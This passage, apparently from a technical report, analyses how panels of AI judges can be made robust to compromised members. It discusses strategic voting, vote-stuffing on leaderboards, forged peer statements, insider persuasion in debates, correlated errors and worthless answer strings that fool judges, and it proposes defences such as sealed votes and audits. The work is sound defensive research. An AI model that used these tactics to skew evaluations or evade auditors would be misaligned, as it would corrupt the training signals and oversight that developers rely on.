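The theorem may not apply to scores, because they lie on a line. Suppose each judge has an ideal score for an answer and likes the result less the further it moves from that ideal in either direction. These preferences, called single-peaked, violate the theorem's condition that voters may hold any ranking, since a judge whose ideal is 8 cannot prefer 3 to 5.

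Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied voting rules for voters who have single-peaked preferences and report only their ideal score. He looked for rules that are strategyproof, treat all voters alike and never choose a result when everyone prefers another. Every such rule takes the median of the n reported scores and n − 1 fixed ballots, which are scores the designer sets in advance.

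A judge whose ideal score is above the median can't bring the median closer to that ideal by misreporting. Reporting a higher score changes nothing, and reporting one below the median can only push the result further away. Under the mean, a judge can gain by exaggerating. If five judges give 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7, a sixth whose ideal is 6 gets a mean of 5.5 by reporting 6, but can get exactly 6 by reporting 9.

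The designer can choose where on the scale to place the fixed ballots. Placing half of them at each end gives the ordinary median (Weymark, 2011, *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*). For seven judges, that means three at the bottom and three at the top. Placing four at the bottom and two at the top gives the third-lowest of the judges' scores, which is useful if the developer mainly fears inflated scores. In our earlier example, the honest judges gave 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7 and two compromised judges gave 10, so the third-lowest score is 5, the honest median. If the compromised judges had given 1 instead, the result would have been 4, the lowest honest score.

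Two common practices break the guarantee. The first is averaging the two middle scores when the number of judges is even. If three judges give 4, 5 and 7, a fourth who wants the result to be 6 gets 5.5 by reporting 6, but gets 6 by reporting 7. Always taking the lower of the two middle scores avoids this.

The other is to compare the medians of two answers, as a panel does when it turns scores into preferences. Suppose one judge's honest scores are 9 for A and 8 for B, while the other two judges give A 5 and 7 and B 6 and 9. If the first judge reports its honest scores, B wins with a median of 8 to A's 7. If it gives B a 1 instead, B's median falls to 6 and A wins. The median is strategyproof when a judge's goal is to bring each answer's median close to its honest score, but this judge's goal is to make A win.

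### How the Borda count gets into training

A developer can use the Borda count without choosing it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a single reward model fitted to comparisons pooled from many annotators ranks answers by their Borda count, defined as the average probability that an answer beats another.

The reason lies in how the fit works. The predicted probability that answer a beats answer b rises with the gap between their scores, r(a) − r(b). At the best fit, the predicted probabilities for each answer must add up to the same total as its observed win rates:

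sum over b of predicted P(a beats b) = sum over b of observed P(a beats b)

An answer with a higher score has a higher total on the left, so it also has a higher total on the right, and that total determines its Borda count.

The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn equally often, and a model that can give any answer any score. Real reward models meet these conditions only roughly. In a small synthetic experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the fitted scores followed the Borda count closely.

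If our five judges each compare all six pairs of answers, they produce 30 labels. When the fifth judge votes B>C>D>A, B wins 12 of these comparisons and A wins 11, so a reward model trained on the pooled labels scores B higher. The developer can prevent this by taking the majority verdict on each pair before training. That leaves six labels, of which A wins three, B two, C one and D none, so the reward model puts A first. Soft labels that record vote shares, such as 60% for A, would make B score higher than A again, because they preserve the win rates of the pooled votes.

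Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested the Borda count's weaknesses on about 100,000 votes from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous language models. The site ranks models by fitting scores to pooled comparisons, which is also how reward models are trained. They simulated an attacker who added up to 10,000 votes to promote one of 55 models. The simplest strategy was to vote for the target whenever it appeared and otherwise for the weaker of the two models shown. This raised models by up to 15 places, and a slower method that recalculated the ranking for every vote raised them by up to 20. A gain of two or three places took less than 2% of the votes.

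Most of these votes need not involve the target. If all pairs of 55 models came up equally often, a given model would appear in 3.6% of them. An auditor who suspects that a judge favours one company's model should therefore also check its verdicts on comparisons between other companies' models. The main results assume that the attacker can tell which models wrote the answers, and Fleisig and colleagues did not try the attack on the live site.

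### Adding answers instead of votes

Someone who controls the list of answers can exploit the Borda count without compromising any judge. Suppose all five judges on a panel are honest, and three of them prefer B to A. An attacker adds C, a slightly worse copy of A. The three judges now rank the answers B>A>C, and the other two rank them A>C>B. With 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place, A beats B by 7 to 6, even though B would still win a direct comparison.

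Fleisig and colleagues simulated this attack by adding ten copies of whichever existing model helped the target most. One model rose from 19th place to 4th, but most gains were between one and seven places.

As a defence, they adapted the harmonic Borda count, which gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. Under this rule, the largest gain from adding models fell from 15 places to 8, but the average rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. They left its effect on strategic voting for future work.

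In its original form, with each judge submitting a full ranking, the harmonic count does resist burying. A judge that moves A from second place to last now takes away only a quarter of a point, so A wins the five-judge example by 3.75 to 3.5. If all honest judges rank A first and B second, the compromised judges need a share of the panel greater than

1 / (3 − 2/m)

to make B win. That is 40% with four answers and never falls below a third, however many answers there are.

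### What it costs to remove the incentive

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when the people who label training data try to steer the model towards their own preferences. Its theory assumes that each labeler values an answer by a weighted sum of its features, and that the developer wants the model that gives the labelers the most total value.

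In one example, there are two labelers, two features and two possible answers. Answer a has half a unit of each feature, and answer b has three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. Labeler 1 values only the first feature and labeler 2 only the second, so answer a has the higher total value, 1 against 0.75. If labeler 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as much as it likes the first, the reported totals become 0.5 for a and 0.75 for b. The system then switches to b, which gives labeler 1 a value of 0.75 instead of 0.5.

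Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that a single strategic labeler can make an existing method choose a model with almost no value to anyone when a nearly ideal one is available. In their example, the labeler claims to care intensely about a feature that nobody values. The attack works only because the honest labelers have weak preferences, so one exaggerated report can outweigh all of theirs combined. If the developer scaled every labeler's report to the same strength, this attack would fail against two or more honest labelers who agree.

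With k labelers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable total value, which is about 14% for seven labelers. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Suppose each labeler has a different favourite worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and all share a second choice worth nearly 1 to each. A dictatorship picks the dictator's favourite, for a total of about 1, while the shared second choice would give nearly k. The bound also holds for randomized methods. It concerns people with conflicting preferences, so it does not imply that a strategyproof panel of seven judges would be right only 14% of the time.

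Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by adding assumptions. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works as follows:

1. Estimate each labeler's feature weights from that labeler's comparisons.
2. Build a range of plausible weights around each estimate.
3. Take the median across labelers for each feature separately, allowing for every combination of plausible weights.
4. Choose the model that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

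A labeler can still gain by lying, but the possible gain shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per labeler. Quadrupling the comparisons roughly halves it. This result requires that the labelers' data cover all the models the system might choose and that each labeler's values be a weighted sum of known features.

The strongest assumption is that the developer can raise or lower each feature independently. The system then only has to decide whether each feature should be high or low, and the sign of the median weight gives the majority's choice. This turns one choice among many models into a series of two-way votes, in which judges gain nothing by lying. Features of real text are rarely so independent. For example, adding detail usually makes an answer longer.

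*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also limits the gain from lying instead of eliminating it, on the grounds that strict strategyproofness is usually too restrictive.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about ordinary pooled training, also assuming that values are weighted sums of features. They show that pooled training is strategyproof in the limit if labelers answer without random error and the model faces the same mix of questions in use as in training. On average, the trained model has the same effect as picking a labeler at random for each question and following that labeler's choice.

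This is consistent with the Borda result because the two describe different uses of the fitted scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues consider a developer who looks for the highest-scoring answer. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a model that chooses each answer with a probability that depends on its score, and Gibbard's 1973 theorem does not cover rules that use chance. Reinforcement learning that pushes a model hard towards high-scoring answers is closer to the Borda case.

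### When the median is not truthful

Whether a rule is strategyproof depends on what the participants want. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, studied labelers who give feedback over many rounds and want as much long-term influence over the system as possible. Each labeler reports a probability that one answer is better than another. If the system uses the median report, a labeler has influence only when its report is the median. Hao and Duan conclude that all the labelers will converge on the same number, which may be unrelated to what any of them believes.

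Moulin's result still holds because his voters want the outcome to be close to their ideal and do not care whose report produced it. A compromised judge trying to raise its reliability weight is more like Hao and Duan's labelers.

Their remedy is to multiply each labeler's weight after every round by

1 − α × (average squared difference between its reports and what actually happened)

where α is a small constant. This rewards honesty. A labeler who believes an answer has an 80% chance of being better expects a squared error of 0.16 if it reports 80%, and 0.20 if it reports 100%. Over time the system's error approaches that of the most accurate labeler. Hao and Duan tested the method only on randomly generated preferences, and it requires the developer to learn later which answer users really preferred.

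Under this rule, a judge gains the most weight by voting honestly, but a judge with a rare trigger can still use that weight on the attacker's items.

### Removing the incentive does not limit the damage

Strategyproofness protects a panel from participants who would tell the truth if lying gained them nothing. A compromised judge has no honest opinion to report, and the attacker submits whatever does the most harm. For example, the median is strategyproof for single scores, but two compromised judges out of seven can still shift it.

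The table compares rules for seven judges and four answers. The last column gives the number of compromised judges needed to defeat an answer when every honest judge ranks it first and the attacker's choice second.

| Rule | Strategyproof? | Compromised judges needed |
|---|---|---|
| One designated judge decides | Yes | 1, if it is the designated judge |
| A judge drawn at random decides each item | Yes | 1, which wins on a seventh of items |
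| Borda count | No | 2 |
| Harmonic Borda count | No | 3 |
| Head-to-head majority votes | No | 4 |

The two strategyproof rules are the easiest to attack. With two compromised judges and honest judges that are right 80% of the time, drawing a judge at random gives the right verdict on 57.1% of targeted yes/no items, compared with 73.7% for a majority vote. A designer who worries about compromised judges should therefore choose a rule by how well it tolerates them. Strategyproofness matters more when the participants are people or companies with a stake in the result.

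For our panel, the best option is to have the judges compare the answers in pairs, take a majority vote on each pair, and accept an answer only if it beats all the others. Suppose there are four answers, errors are independent across judges and pairs, and two compromised judges always put the best answer last and the second-best first. The best answer then wins all three of its comparisons 40% of the time, and the second-best does so 26% of the time. The attacker gets its choice accepted about as often as in a simple two-way vote, but it can also leave about a third of the targeted items without a winner.

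## Whether judges should see one another's verdicts

Every tolerance calculated so far assumes sealed votes, where each judge's prompt contains only the rubric and the item, and only the aggregator sees all the verdicts. Many panels instead let at least one judge see the others' verdicts. In a multi-agent debate, the judges read one another's verdicts and reasons and then vote again. In other designs, a final judge reads the others' opinions and decides alone. Either way, a compromised judge can change other judges' verdicts as well as cast its own vote.

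### How persuasion uses up the tolerance

Suppose one of our seven judges is compromised and persuades two honest ones on the items the attacker targets. The aggregator then receives three wrong votes, as if three judges were compromised, and the panel's accuracy on these items falls from 90.1% to 41.0%. If two judges are compromised, as our specification allows, they need to persuade only two honest judges to control every targeted item.

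Persuasion will not work every time. Let s be the probability that a message from the attacker turns an honest judge's correct verdict into a wrong one. If the discussion corrects no mistakes, an honest judge's accuracy falls from p to p(1 − s), and the largest share of compromised judges that a large panel can absorb becomes

1 − 1 / (2p(1 − s))

At 80% accuracy, this limit is 37.5% when nobody is persuaded. It falls to zero when s reaches 37.5%.

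Open voting also breaks the specification's assumption that the attacker cannot see the other verdicts, so a compromised judge can save its wrong votes for items on which the other judges are closely split.

### Forged opinions

An attacker that can alter the messages judges receive, for instance through a compromised program that passes them along, may not need to control a judge. *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels* (Shu, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with seven judges from seven companies. Each judge looked at an image, a question and two answers, and chose the better answer. In a separate run, each judge also read a short statement about a detail on which the answers disagreed. The prompt presented the statement as another panel member's independent judgment, but a model outside the panel had written it to be confident, plausible and false.

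The forged statements overturned 35.4% of 4,168 correct verdicts on one dataset and 33.2% of 500 on another. The rate ranged from 17.1% for the most resistant judge to 47.9% for the most susceptible. If one compromised judge had a 35.4% chance of overturning each correct verdict from our six honest judges, independently of the others, the panel would be right on only 37.6% of targeted items.

Real mistakes by panel members overturned 23.6% and 12.5% of correct verdicts on the two datasets, fewer than the forged statements did. But the forgeries were written to be concise and confident, so this comparison does not show that forgery itself makes a statement more persuasive.

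Source labels made no measurable difference. Shu showed judges statements they had written themselves, labelled either as their own or as a peer's. The share of correct verdicts that judges overturned differed by 0.17 percentage points between the two labels, within the margin of error. Merely labelling an opinion as somebody else's is therefore unlikely to make a judge more careful with it.

Checking the statements against independently collected opinions worked much better. Each judge had described the disputed detail before seeing the two answers or anyone else's opinion. The defence compared a quoted statement with the majority view in the other judges' descriptions. If the statement conflicted with that view, the defence discarded it and kept the judge's original verdict. On the larger dataset, this blocked 84.9% of the false statements and cut the net accuracy loss from 20.3 percentage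 points to 0.5. It also rejected 4.9% of genuine, correct statements by panel members.

The defence depends on the majority being right. It wrongly blocked 15.1% of forged statements that happened to be true, as one would expect if the majority was wrong about the detail that often. Shu warns that coordinated forgeries or a blind spot shared by the whole panel could defeat it. The defence also requires independent opinions, which a panel doesn't collect if it starts with a discussion.

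### Peer pressure and persuasive insiders

Peers' verdicts can sway judges even when no argument accompanies them. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, had six open-weight models label content as safe or unsafe. When the models judged alone, their majority flagged 21.6% of harmless items as unsafe. The models then judged each item again after reading a message from six invented peers. The majority flagged 43.0% of harmless items when the peers abstained and 100% when all six called the item unsafe.

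One wrong peer raised the rate at which judges abandoned a correct "safe" verdict by about 12 percentage points. If a compromised judge had that effect on each honest judge in our panel, the panel would be right on 75.2% of targeted items.

When peers urged the models to switch their verdict to "unsafe", they did so 75.3% of the time, compared with 16.8% when peers urged "safe". This favours an attacker who wants good answers rejected. An attacker who wants harmful content approved can try claiming authority instead. When a supposed senior reviewer called harmful items safe, Qwen2.5-7B reversed 99.4% of its correct verdicts and Llama-3.1-8B reversed 75.8%, while two of the six models reversed none.

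Susceptibility to peers also varied among newer commercial models. After seeing peers' verdicts, GPT-4.1-mini flagged 8–20% of the harmless items it had passed, depending on the dataset, and GPT-5.4-mini flagged 12–58%. Telling a judge to think independently does not reliably fix this, since it restored only 44% of the verdicts that Qwen2.5-7B had changed.

A skilled insider can do more harm than these fixed messages. In November 2026, *Persuasion from Within* reported debates in which one insider reduced the honest agents' accuracy from 69% to 25%. Only the honest agents' final answers counted towards the result, so disqualifying the insider's vote would not have helped. A monitoring model that read the transcripts identified the insider in 13% of the debates. The best defence that filtered incoming messages raised accuracy only to 46%. Training the honest agents to resist persuasion restored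 accuracy to 69%, but the study did not test an insider that had adapted to this defence. A developer also cannot retrain a judge it can access only through another company's interface.

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* identifies two ways to limit a persuasive agent besides reducing the others' trust in it: adding honest agents and making them more attached to their own first opinions. It also notes that stubborn agents have more trouble reaching a consensus. Sealed voting makes every judge completely stubborn. This would be a problem for agents that had to agree on a plan, but a judge panel can simply count votes.

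### What honest judges gain from discussion

Discussion has a clear advantage when one judge notices something that the others can check. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked judges to find the faulty steps in long mathematical solutions. Each judge first listed the faults it had found, with step numbers and supporting quotations. The judges then debated the lists, or another model merged them. A jury of three copies of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b beat three commercial models working alone by up to 12 points on a 100-point accuracy measure. The jury with debate cost 15.6% as much as the most expensive of the three commercial models, which did not include GPT-5.4, the best single judge in the study.

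Evidence on ordinary verdicts is more mixed. *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan et al., 2025) compared debate with majority voting among seven judges based on the same model. Debate was more accurate in 15 of the 22 combinations of model and dataset, less accurate in six and equal in one. It improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on all six datasets, with the largest gain from 77.75% to 81.83%, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 81.8% to 74.0% on one dataset. Many of the other differences were small enough to be noise.

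Hu and colleagues also proved that debate beats the initial majority vote under assumptions that include at least one judge starting with the right understanding of the task. They also assumed that the judges' responses are independent pieces of evidence once that understanding is fixed. A compromised judge violates this second assumption because it chooses its response to mislead.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, reached a less favourable theoretical result. In their model, each agent keeps a running count for every possible answer and adds one whenever a peer gives that answer. Suppose an honest judge's counts are 4 for the right label and 1 for the wrong one, so its belief in the right label is 80%. It then reads six verdicts from honest judges that are each right 80% of the time. On average this adds 4.8 to one count and 1.2 to the other, giving

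(4 + 4.8) / (5 + 6) = 80%

When all the peers are honest, discussion can help or hurt on a particular item, but it doesn't change the judge's belief in the right answer on average. If one of the six peers is compromised and always wrong, the average additions become 4 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, and the judge's belief in the right answer falls to 8/11, or 73%. In the next round the honest peers are less accurate too, and the judge's belief falls to 68%.

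Choi and colleagues tested five copies of Qwen2.5-7B on seven tasks. Majority voting averaged 76.9%, and the best form of debate averaged 73.8%. Only one task involved preference labels, and every method scored close to 50% on it, so it provides little evidence about judges.

The two theorems are compatible. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) explains that the neutral result requires symmetry, meaning that an agent's belief matches the average belief of its peers. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that debate can improve on the neutral result if agents' stated confidence tracks their accuracy, because right answers then have more influence. This helps only among honest judges, since a compromised judge can report any confidence. The same paper also shows that more varied first answers help, because an agent is then more likely to start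 with the right one.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar benefit from mixing models. They gave about half of each panel's judges a false belief about a scientific topic, then asked the panel which of two statements was true. In seven-judge panels drawn from a pool of five models, discussion raised the judges' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of seven copies of one model, accuracy went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change within the margin of error.

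Forcing three copies of one model to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority gave way 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for judges in the majority. When the same kind of panel could end in disagreement, minority judges that were right still changed their verdicts more often (25.8%) than those that were wrong (17.7%). In mixed panels, minority judges that were wrong changed their verdicts more often than those that were right.

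Discussion can also strengthen biases. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, paired a judge with a critic whose prompt encouraged disagreement. In one pairing, 77.2% of verdicts stayed the same when the two answers swapped places, but after one round of discussion only 59.4% did. A final judge that read several independent opinions resisted bias better. On a panel that may be attacked, however, that design gives one judge the final decision and lets a compromised member write directly into that judge's prompt.

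### Why agreement after discussion is weak evidence

Agreement among all seven judges is much weaker evidence of a correct verdict after a discussion than before it. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven AI judges from different companies decide whether programs were correct, first alone and then in three rounds of discussion. The share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% in the first round of discussion, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. When judges changed their verdicts, 96.3% of the changes were towards the majority they had seen.

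Before the discussion, at least one judge dissented in about two thirds of the panel's wrong decisions. By the third round, every wrong decision was unanimous. Shu also tried a simple outside check, replacing one judge's vote with the result of running some of the program's tests. This corrected 8 of 2,037 decisions based on sealed votes but none after one round of discussion, because a single vote cannot change a lopsided result.

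These figures cover the 291 of 600 programs on which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round. Those programs were easier than average, since unreadable verdicts were more common on contested programs.

In a comparison run, asking the judges to reconsider without showing them any other opinion produced 79.6% of the rise in unanimity. A changed verdict therefore does not prove that other judges persuaded the one that changed it, let alone that an attack took place.

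### Sealed votes first, discussion afterwards

A panel can collect sealed votes and still hold a discussion. In *JudgePanel* (2026), three evaluators give independent verdicts and discuss an item only if they disagree. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a design for knowledge bases maintained by AI agents, lets reviewers form their own assessments before they see others' arguments.

Limiting discussion to close votes saves money, but those are also the votes an attacker can most easily change. If one of our seven judges is compromised, 4–3 splits make up 32.8% of targeted items. If the panel discussed only those splits, it would be right on 98.3% of targeted items if discussion always led to the right label, and on 65.5% if it always led to the wrong one. With sealed votes and no discussion, the panel is right on 90.1%.

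The safest compromise is to keep the sealed majority as the panel's label unless evidence from outside the panel, such as a test result or a human reviewer's decision, supports a change. Judges can use the discussion to point the reviewer to a faulty step or a missed fact, but they cannot overturn the label by persuasion alone, so the tolerance calculated for sealed votes still applies.

The aggregator should save every sealed verdict before any judge sees another's opinion, then record each later verdict and what the judge read in between. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also recommends keeping the individual ballots for later audits. Hu and Qu suggest giving less weight to votes that change sharply after judges see shared material. To distinguish persuasion from ordinary second thoughts, the developer can have the same judges reconsider a sample of items without seeing any opinions.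 If judges abandon correct verdicts much more often after reading one member's arguments, an auditor should investigate that member, even if its voting record looks normal.

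## What correlated errors do to the tolerance

Sealed voting stops judges from influencing one another, but they can still make the same mistakes. The tolerances in the earlier table are based on the assumption that honest judges err independently. When their errors are correlated, their votes provide less evidence than the same number of independent votes would, and adding more judges soon stops helping.

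### The effective number of votes

Record a judge's result on each item as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose every judge's results have variance v and every pair of judges has correlation ρ, so each pair has covariance ρv. The share of judges that are wrong on an item is the average of n such numbers. Its variance adds up n terms of v and n(n − 1) terms of ρv, and divides the total by n²:

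v × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

For m independent judges, the variance would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This equals n when the errors are uncorrelated and 1 when they are identical. As n grows, it approaches 1/ρ, so judges whose errors correlate at 0.4 never count for more than 2.5 votes. Acharya and colleagues derive the same formula for scores, and Kohli takes it from Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook on survey sampling.

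### How strongly judges' errors correlate

Kohli gave nine judges from seven model families pairs of sentences, and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Five judges were equivalent to 1.96, and no number of similar judges would exceed 2.6. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature made almost no difference, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the figure for all nine to 1.94.

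All nine judges were right on 29.0% of the items and all nine were wrong on 5.1%. If they had erred independently, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one item in 1,000. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

Some of these errors are debatable. On 22 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, fewer than half of the human annotators had chosen the label counted as correct. But ambiguity does not explain the whole result. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. On RewardBench, a set of preference comparisons with clear answers, they were worth 1.99.

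Better weighting recovered little of the lost accuracy. Kohli compared the panel with a simulation in which the same judges erred independently, and measured how much of the accuracy gap each rule closed. Dawid–Skene closed 10.5% of it on one dataset but did worse than plain majority on another. Weighting judges by their accuracy on known answers closed less than 1% on the main dataset. A third method, which gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap, closed 20.6% on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on another dataset from 88.7% to 86.2%.

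Newer and stronger judges share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. The three were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.68). The estimate is rough because there were so few errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project to label products for online shops, measured a correlation of 0.36 across 21 combinations of model and prompt.

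| Panel | Average correlation | Effective votes | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine judges (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Five small open models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Three leading commercial models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

A panel with a low effective number can still beat each of its members, as the *SynthAVE* panel did, but Kohli's best single judge matched or beat the panel on every dataset. A higher effective number does not guarantee better verdicts. When Hossain and colleagues combined six commercial judges with five small open ones, the effective number rose to 3.83, but the majority was right on 91.5% of the RewardBench pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

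### The seven-judge panel with shared errors

Suppose that all the honest judges on our panel cast the same vote on 40% of items, and that this vote is right 80% of the time. On the other 60% they err independently, as before. The errors of any two honest judges then have a correlation of 0.4, and seven honest judges are worth 2.06 independent votes.

With up to three compromised judges, at least four are honest. When they vote as one, they win, so the panel is right on 80% of the shared items. Its overall accuracy is therefore

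0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × (accuracy with independent errors)

The table gives the results. The last column uses a different model with the same correlation.

| Compromised judges | Independent errors | Shared draw on 40% of items | Varying difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.7% | 90.0% | 83.8% |
| 1 | 90.1% | 86.1% | 79.7% |
| 2 | 73.7% | 76.2% | 73.2% |
| 3 | 41.0% | 56.6% | 60.1% |

The shared draw pulls the panel's accuracy towards 80%, the accuracy of one honest judge, which lowers the accuracy of a clean panel and raises that of a heavily corrupted one. Correlation doesn't change how many mistakes honest judges make, but it concentrates them in fewer items. A clean panel can outvote up to three mistakes on an item, so it does better when mistakes are scattered. With three compromised judges, one mistake by an honest judge is enough to make the panel's verdict wrong, so the panel does better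 when the four honest judges make their mistakes on the same items.

The effect on the tolerance depends on the standard the panel has to meet. If the panel only has to beat a coin flip, its tolerance rises from two to three. If it has to beat one honest judge, the tolerance stays at one under the shared draw. If it has to be right on 90% of targeted items, the tolerance disappears, because even the clean panel is right on only 89.999%.

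Adding judges helps less when errors are correlated. With independent errors, adding four honest judges was enough to reach 90% with two compromised members. With the shared draw, those eleven judges reach only 86.9%, and the developer would need fifteen to reach 90%. Our specification also requires 95% accuracy on ordinary items, which no number of judges can reach because the limit for a large clean panel is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 100% = 92%.

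In the varying-difficulty model, each item has its own probability q that a judge gets it right. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, draw q from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1:

q ~ Beta(ps, (1 − p)s), where s = 1/ρ − 1

Here p is the judges' average accuracy. Yang and colleagues tested the formula on juries made by sampling one model several times, with errors that correlated at 0.66 to 0.97. On two datasets, the formula's median error in predicting the jury's accuracy was 0.8 and 0.4 percentage points. Assuming independence gave errors of 7.8 and 9.3 points.

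*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) applied the same distribution to panels of four different models solving problems. With an added term for how often wrong answers coincide, the distribution predicted the accuracy of a panel's most common answer to within 2.8 points on average across seven benchmarks.

We can check both models against Kohli's main dataset by entering the judges' average error rate of 32.5% and correlation of 0.39, and treating each vote as either right or wrong.

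| Outcome | Observed | Shared draw | Varying difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine judges right | 29.0% | 28.2% | 28.8% |
| All nine judges wrong | 5.1% | 12.7% | 4.7% |
| Panel right | 72.0% | 79.2% | 70.9% |

The varying-difficulty model fits much better, so a designer should probably take its lower figures for our panel more seriously. Under this model, adding unlimited honest judges would raise the clean panel's accuracy only from 83.8% to 85.0%, because most judges are wrong on some items. "Difficulty" here means difficulty for language models, since Kohli grouped the items by how much people disagreed about them and found that this explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel and independent voters.

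The effective number of votes does not determine a panel's accuracy. Our clean panel has 2.06 effective votes under both models, but it is right on 90.0% of items under one and 83.8% under the other. Three independent judges would be right on 89.6%.

### Attacks that need no compromised judge

The accuracy figures hold only if the attacker's items are typical. An attacker who picks items that most honest judges get wrong doesn't need to compromise any judges. In our clean panel, the majority is wrong on 10.0% of items with the shared draw and 16.2% with varying difficulty. Having 2f + 1 judges gives no protection on those items, because the panel returns the wrong label even when f is zero.

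The attacker can find such items by running publicly available models. It may not need the same models the panel uses, since judges from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Which wrong answer they give is often predictable too. In Kohli's main dataset, "contradiction" was the correct label for only 16.5% of items, but it was the panel's wrong answer on about half of the items that all nine judges got wrong.

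*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern in multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

An attacker can also write items that exploit a weakness the judges share. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) asked judges to compare worthless answers with the correct reference answer. The worthless answers were short strings such as a semicolon, the word "Solution" or the phrase "Thought process:". A majority vote accepted 44% to 67% of them, depending on the string, although nobody had tampered with any judge. These judges had at most 14 billion parameters, and larger ones may resist better.

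Compromised judges make such weaknesses easier to exploit. If the attacker controls two of our seven judges, two honest judges that share a mistake are enough to give it a majority. Small clusters of this kind do occur. Hossain and colleagues found that removing one cluster of judges with correlated errors corrected 104 of 319 RewardBench pairs that their ten-judge panel had got wrong.

The average correlation can hide this danger. In a controlled test, Hossain and colleagues changed the reference labels so that a group of judges with a strong position bias was wrong on up to 20% of the pairs. The majority vote became less reliable, even though the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number of votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

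A compromised judge can raise the panel's effective number of votes in the same way. Suppose one of our seven judges is wrong on the 2% of items that contain a trigger and right on all others. Its errors are unrelated to the honest judges' errors, so the effective number of votes rises from 2.06 to 2.58. A developer who chose judges for their independence would prefer the compromised judge to an honest replacement.

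Shared errors do less harm when there are many possible wrong answers. Liu calculates a "shared-error floor", the probability that every model gives the same wrong answer. For panels of four models, the floor was between 0% and 0.4% on three sets of mathematics problems, 3.0% on graduate-level science questions and 14.3% on a test with ten options per question. Wrong answers to a mathematics problem usually differ from each other, so the right one can win with only a few votes, but with yes/no labels every wrong vote supports the same wrong label.

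For items with a definite final answer, a developer can have each model solve the problem itself, as Liu did, and compare the panel's most common answer with the submitted one. The models never read the submitted answer, so manipulative text in it cannot sway them. This method does not work for qualities such as style, and an attacker who writes the question can still choose one that misleads most models.

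### A guarantee that correlation empties

Scores raise the same problem. The probability that Acharya and colleagues attach to their error limit for the geometric median assumes independent judges. For correlated judges, they replace it with

1 − 1 / (β² × N_eff)

As before, β is the extra share of judges that may fall outside the cluster of good scores. N_eff is the effective number of votes, calculated from the correlation between the judges' chances of scoring near the truth.

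The formula gives a positive value only if N_eff exceeds 1/β². β and the compromised share α must add up to less than one half, so β² is below one quarter and N_eff must exceed 4 even when no judge is compromised. That requires a correlation below 0.25. Acharya and colleagues measured correlations of 0.45 to 0.53 on two benchmarks. Correlations that high limit N_eff to about 2, however many judges the developer adds. With two of seven judges compromised, β must be below 3/14, so N_eff would have to exceed 21.8, which requires a correlation below 0.05.

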